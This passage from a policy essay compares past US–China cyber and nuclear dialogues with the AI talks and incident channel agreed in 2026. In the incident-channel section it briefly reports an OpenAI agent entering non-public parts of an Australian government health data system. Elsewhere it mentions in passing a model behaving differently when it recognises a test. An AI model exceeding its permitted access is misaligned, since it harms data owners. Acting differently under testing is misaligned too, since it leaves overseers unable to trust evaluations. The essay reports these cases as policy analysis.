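The CSIS–CICIR dialogue also paused. The indictments cannot fully explain the pause, since a round was due in late 2013, months before the charges. The unofficial talks resumed in February 2015, while the working group was still suspended.

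The two governments reached an official agreement on commercial hacking suddenly, in September 2015. That April, Obama had signed an order allowing sanctions on foreigners who profited from cyber theft, and at the end of August American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington within weeks, and China first sent Meng Jianzhu, the Party's head of domestic security, for several days of talks. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of business secrets to give its companies an advantage, but they did not restrict spying for national security.

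In the nine rounds of unofficial talks that Harold and colleagues reviewed, Chinese participants would not even discuss treating commercial espionage differently from other spying. Seven months after the last of those rounds, President Xi accepted the distinction. The threat of sanctions explains this quick change much better than the talks do. No known event in the dialogue accounts for it, whereas sanctions on the eve of a state visit would have embarrassed Xi badly. The talks may have helped Chinese officials understand exactly what Washington wanted stopped, but American leaders had been saying it in public for years.

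China could also make this promise without revealing anything about its own hackers. An official nuclear dialogue would have required more openness, and the United States had no similarly strong threat to push China into one.

The agreement had some effect, at least for a while. FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement cannot have caused all of it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military and public exposure of Chinese hacking as causes. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State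 Security.

Obama and Xi also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which met three times between December 2015 and December 2016. Its most practical product was the email channel for reporting incidents, a shared address that took the two governments nine months to set up. The Trump administration replaced the ministerial dialogue with one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017. Yao recalls that almost all dialogues between the two governments halted as relations deteriorated under Trump.

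### Nuclear talks since 2020

The first attempt to revive the nuclear exchange was the review that Roberts organised with CACDA, the Chinese association that had co-hosted the Hawaii rounds. About a dozen experts from each country met online in September 2020 and agreed that simply restarting the old dialogue would be difficult. Senior Chinese participants described both a new willingness in Beijing to talk "on any topic" and continued opposition. One said the government had asked think tanks to recommend subjects.

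The two governments finally held official talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but there was no second meeting. In July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry publicly confirmed that it had put further consultations on hold. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that China cited displeasure with American arms transfers to Taiwan. China had given the same reason in 2008. China gives up little by cancelling a meeting to protest against arms sales, especially since it never much wanted the meeting.

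In March 2024, between the official talks and their suspension, an unofficial group met for two days in Shanghai. Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters report, relies on two American delegates, who said the Chinese representatives had told them China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. According to NEXTA's *US and Beijing hold talks on 'nuclear' issue*, a summary of the same report, the Chinese were confident of winning a war over Taiwan without nuclear weapons and repeated that China did not seek parity. The Chinese delegation consisted of analysts and former officers, so this was Track 2, although Reuters called it "semi-official". Calling it the first such meeting in five years leaves out the academic exchange of autumn 2019 and the online meetings. The State Department called the talks useful but no substitute for official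 ones, the position it had held throughout the Pacific Forum years.

The organisers of a separate series of talks have tried to find a nuclear subject that China could take up without revealing secrets. The talks cover "fail-safe" measures, the safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Grandview Institution in Beijing hosted workshops in October 2024 and October 2025 with support from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The participants want each nuclear-armed state to review its own safeguards, as the United States did in 1990–92 and 2022–24. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* stresses that such a review needs no treaty or verification, and that a government need not share the results.

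This removes the objection about secrecy, and a review does not depend on the size of an arsenal. It also requires very little of either government towards the other. The participants in 2025 wanted to move up to Track 1.5, although their talks already met the usual definition because serving Chinese officials attended. They were invited to an arms control forum that China's defence ministry was to host in Changsha in 2026. They planned a third workshop for about October 2026, and it took place in Beijing on 9 and 10 November. NTI reports that the participants worked on principles for fail-safe reviews and discussed how to encourage governments to conduct them.

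Official contacts have also quietly resumed. In 2026, American and Chinese officials met on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings to discuss a US allegation that China had carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. Accounts of these contacts differ. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) cites a CNN report that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this.

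In public, China continued to set conditions. Its Washington embassy said on 15 October that arms control consultations were possible if the United States created the conditions for them, in particular by respecting China's key interests, according to Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026). The next day, the foreign ministry said that the United States should first meet its special responsibility for nuclear disarmament, according to Chinese state broadcaster CRI's *외교부 "미국은 핵 군축에 관한 특별 우선 책임 우선 이행해야"* (2026).

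On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The promise is one sentence in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control, a departure from his government's usual position, according to the Arms Control Association. The omission may mean little, given what China's foreign ministry had said a month earlier.

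Xi also spoke of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). This phrase uses "strategic stability" in the broad Chinese sense that had puzzled American participants in the 2000s. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the presidents set no timetable for the new dialogue. They also announced no arms control negotiations.

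## Which lessons carry over to talks on AI

Unofficial US–China talks on AI are spread across many series of meetings, whereas the nuclear experts had one main series. The longest-running AI series, now about seven years old, pairs the Brookings Institution in Washington with Tsinghua University in Beijing. In May 2024, experts from the two countries also met in Bangkok to discuss military AI. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, has counted 12 dialogues between Chinese and Western participants. Unlike the nuclear experts, these groups work alongside governments that have begun to discuss the subject themselves.

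### Official talks since 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The officials discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026). In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The next event CCTV lists is Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI.

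The next session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the agreement. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

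It is unclear whether that round took place. On 8 October China's foreign ministry would not say when officials would meet or how senior they would be, and referred the question to the responsible department. On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

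Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this a major achievement of the trip. Neither *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, nor *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, the Chinese state news agency's account reprinted by Xiong (2026), mentions a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may have counted the summit as the November exchange.

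The Chinese account does not mention a military agreement either. In it, Xi says only that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Accounts of the 2006 summit differed in a similar way, with Americans remembering a commitment to nuclear talks and a Chinese participant remembering a suggestion. Until Beijing describes the military agreement in its own words, Bessent's account is evidence of what Washington thinks it obtained.

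### Where the 2024 statement came from

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in Track 2 meetings on military AI, says the Lima statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". He made the claim in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), which quotes no Chinese participant.

Official diplomacy could have produced the two presidents' statement without the unofficial talks, so Shanahan's "only possible" is too strong, although he knows what the groups discussed. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in nuclear decisions, and American officials had publicly urged China to make a similar commitment. The statement also required little of either president, since neither had any known plan to let a computer launch nuclear weapons, and it involved no inspections.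 Unofficial talks may well have helped by showing Chinese officials that they could discuss the subject without revealing how China commands its nuclear forces.

Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gives NPR a better-documented example, though it does not concern AI. China cut off direct talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran says the Americans used Track II meetings to float ideas about how senior the officials in renewed military talks should be and what the talks should cover, then negotiated through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks in 2023.

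Beran was in a position to see both steps, so her account of how the ideas travelled deserves more weight than a participant's general impression. It also shows that unofficial talks are useful when a government already knows what it wants and needs a low-risk way to test the details, as the White House did. In the nuclear case, the Chinese experts had recommended official talks, but Beijing did not want them.

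### Agreeing on terms and topics

Santoro and Gromoll draw the lesson about vocabulary from the nuclear delegations' slow start. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants have taken a similar view and worked on a shared glossary for AI. The White House calls the two governments' dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said in September that it respected the American wording.

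This difference is probably harmless as long as both sides know that "SI" means AI. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a reader of the American text could wonder whether an "SI incident" includes a mistake by an ordinary chatbot.

The wording of the November agreement is a more serious problem. Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a decision to move a supply truck. In the same interview he made a much narrower promise, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Its meaning depends on what counts as "major" and as "involved". An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in some sense. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*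 that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Unofficial groups could usefully work through cases like the officer's, much as the nuclear experts worked through the terms "escalation control" and "first strike" in small groups.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests that the two countries begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The record mostly supports starting narrowly. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking covered one practice, and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons covered one kind of decision, while broader discussions of cyberspace went on for years with little progress.

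But China may not accept a narrow agenda. Bessent expects the official dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, while China's public summary mentions only "risks and benefits". In September its foreign ministry described AI talks as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese participants in the nuclear talks had likewise preferred to discuss the whole relationship, and those in the cyber talks had wanted a response to the code of conduct China had proposed at the UN. American organisers who limit the agenda to topics such as model testing should therefore expect Chinese participants to raise these broader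 issues.

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, wants the governments to start more broadly, with both leaders signaling that their countries need to work together on AI safety and on the risk of AI being used for hacking or biological weapons. This fits the Chinese view that trust has to begin at the top. It is also compatible with Chan's advice, since a general signal from the leaders could give specialists permission to take up narrow questions.

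### Who attends

The organisers of the nuclear dialogues learned to value officers from China's missile force, who could explain things that university scholars could only guess at. Shanahan plays a similar role on the American side of the military AI meetings. He says that the Chinese participants have changed, and that they now acknowledge China is behind in some areas but consider AI too important not to discuss.

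The official talks look less promising in this respect. A treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for trade held the September session, and China's commerce ministry reported on it. Both officials can speak with authority about tariffs and chips, but they would need experts to explain how a military uses AI to choose targets, or why a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The governments have not published a list of participants, so such experts may already be involved. If not, unofficial meetings are the easiest place to bring them together.

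### Ties to governments and political shocks

Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who takes part in an economic dialogue that includes AI, told NPR that unofficial talks need some support from both governments. In his view, they can lay groundwork and gain time but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Santoro reached a similar conclusion about the nuclear talks.

Close ties do not require an official at every meeting. Beran's example needed only someone who could take a reply back to the White House. Chinese leaders also use unofficial contacts, although sometimes mainly to publicize a message. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman that the two countries should discuss global rules for AI. Xinhua published his remarks almost immediately in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*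 (2026), so the exchange was hardly confidential.

China could once argue that a successful unofficial dialogue made official nuclear talks unnecessary. That argument is harder to make about AI now that both governments have agreed to talk. The danger is that officials will meet occasionally to show that the dialogue exists and leave the difficult subjects to experts who have no authority to decide them.

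Political shocks are the most predictable problem. The American indictments of 2014 interrupted official cyber talks, arms sales to Taiwan interrupted official nuclear talks, and the Pelosi visit interrupted military talks. Beran's account suggests keeping unofficial meetings going during a break so that officials have somewhere to work out how to resume.

The AI talks have survived one early test. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The summit went ahead, and Xi still called for more communication on AI risks. But Xi had much more to lose by cancelling a visit by Trump to a summit that China was hosting than he would by cancelling a working-level session on AI.

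### Two channels for incidents

The AI incident channel has an obvious predecessor in the email channel that the two governments set up after their 2015 cybersecurity agreement, but the new channel's task seems harder.

| | Cyber email channel | AI incident channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who staffs it | Agencies working under the ministerial dialogue on cybercrime | Neither government has said |
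| What triggers a message | One country finds a harmful website or computer in the other and wants help | A "serious incident" involving a country's own models, with no public definition |
| What must follow | A timely reply, and help with the investigation where national law allows | Neither government has said |

In the cyber channel, the country that suffers the harm usually sends the message, because it wants something from the other side. Bessent describes the AI channel as a way for each government to warn the other about an incident involving its own models. The government sending the warning would have to admit a failure to its main rival, and perhaps reveal what the model could do, so it will be tempted to wait until it knows more.

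A government may not know that an AI incident has happened. In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI got into non-public parts of an Australian government health data system. According to CCTV, OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and told the Australians on 10 September. The US government cannot promptly warn China about an incident that an American company has not yet noticed. A US–China warning channel therefore depends on rules in each country that require companies to look for such incidents and report them to their own government.

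Another case from the same CCTV report shows how hard it will be to set a threshold. The report cites CNN's account of an American patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence just in time. No model had escaped or attacked anyone, and the error stayed inside the American military. But if the ship had been Chinese and the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would urgently have wanted to know that a chatbot's mistake was the cause. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to send a warning and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

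It isn't even clear whether the channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it to be already running by early October. In November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. These statements could both be true if officials have exchanged contact details but not procedures.

CCTV and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, compare the idea to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was in fact an encrypted telegraph link opened in 1963. The email channel is a better model in one respect, because the people at both ends got practice by routinely using it for minor incidents. The two governments could practice with AI by exchanging reports of small failures, perhaps ones already public, before they need the channel for a serious one.

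### Where the comparison fits badly

Governments own nuclear weapons and employ most of the people who understand them, but private companies build the most advanced AI models and know most about how they fail, so a useful dialogue on AI probably needs some company staff. Those staff have commercial interests that a retired missile officer does not. In September the heads of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic urged Washington to coordinate with China on slowing AI development. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), many in China saw this as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Beijing called the American debate "fear-mongering", and Trump also rejected a slowdown.

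Talks on AI can also give away more than talks on nuclear strategy did. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, worries that discussing advanced AI could spread dangerous capabilities. For example, a method for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen may show what a successful design would require. Techniques that make a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an army. The nuclear delegations could explain why they feared missile defence without helping anyone build a warhead. Organisers of AI talks should decide beforehand what participants may discuss. Incident reporting, for example, is a safer subject than the details of dangerous tests.

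Disputes over technology also take up a larger part of the AI agenda. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and accuses Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the American ones' answers. Beijing accuses Washington of trying to hold Chinese AI back. Beran says both sides' fear of being held back makes AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss. On this point, the cyber talks are a closer precedent than the nuclear talks because they also mixed security with commercial complaints.

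Unofficial talks serve a different purpose once official talks exist. The Pacific Forum spent years trying to persuade China that governments should meet. AI experts can instead prepare definitions and examples for officials who have already agreed to meet. This task is more modest, and its results are more likely to be used. The experts also have less time, because a glossary that took five years to write would describe systems no longer in use.

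### The case against such talks

An American sceptic could argue that the country with the more advanced technology has more to lose from an open discussion. Critics said much the same about the nuclear dialogue. Bessent supports the official dialogue but calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The objection is convincing for meetings that cover how to build or test the most capable models, but much less so for a discussion of who answers the incident channel at night.

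Pressure worked better than conversation in the case of the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, because China was hacking deliberately and could decide to stop. Pressure is less useful against accidents, since neither government wants them and threatening sanctions does not help anyone recognise one. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, told CCTV that Washington and Moscow could cooperate against nuclear war because neither wanted it, and that likewise no country wants AI to take over.

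Hinton's comparison makes cooperation sound easier than it was. The superpowers set up their direct link only after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war. A shared wish to avoid disaster also did not prevent the misunderstanding about attacks on satellites. The two sides discovered it because they were talking, which is a better argument for AI dialogue than the common interest alone.

Some Chinese, by contrast, worry that talk of shared danger is a way to slow China down. American assurances are unlikely to remove this suspicion while Washington keeps tightening chip controls. Sacks says she nevertheless hears a "sense of shared vulnerability" in the meetings she attends, and that people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus. She and Shanahan take part in these talks, which gives them a reason to view the talks favorably. Still, if AI talks cost as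 little as the nuclear dialogue did, preventing even a few misunderstandings would make them worthwhile, provided that participants do not share the most dangerous technical details.
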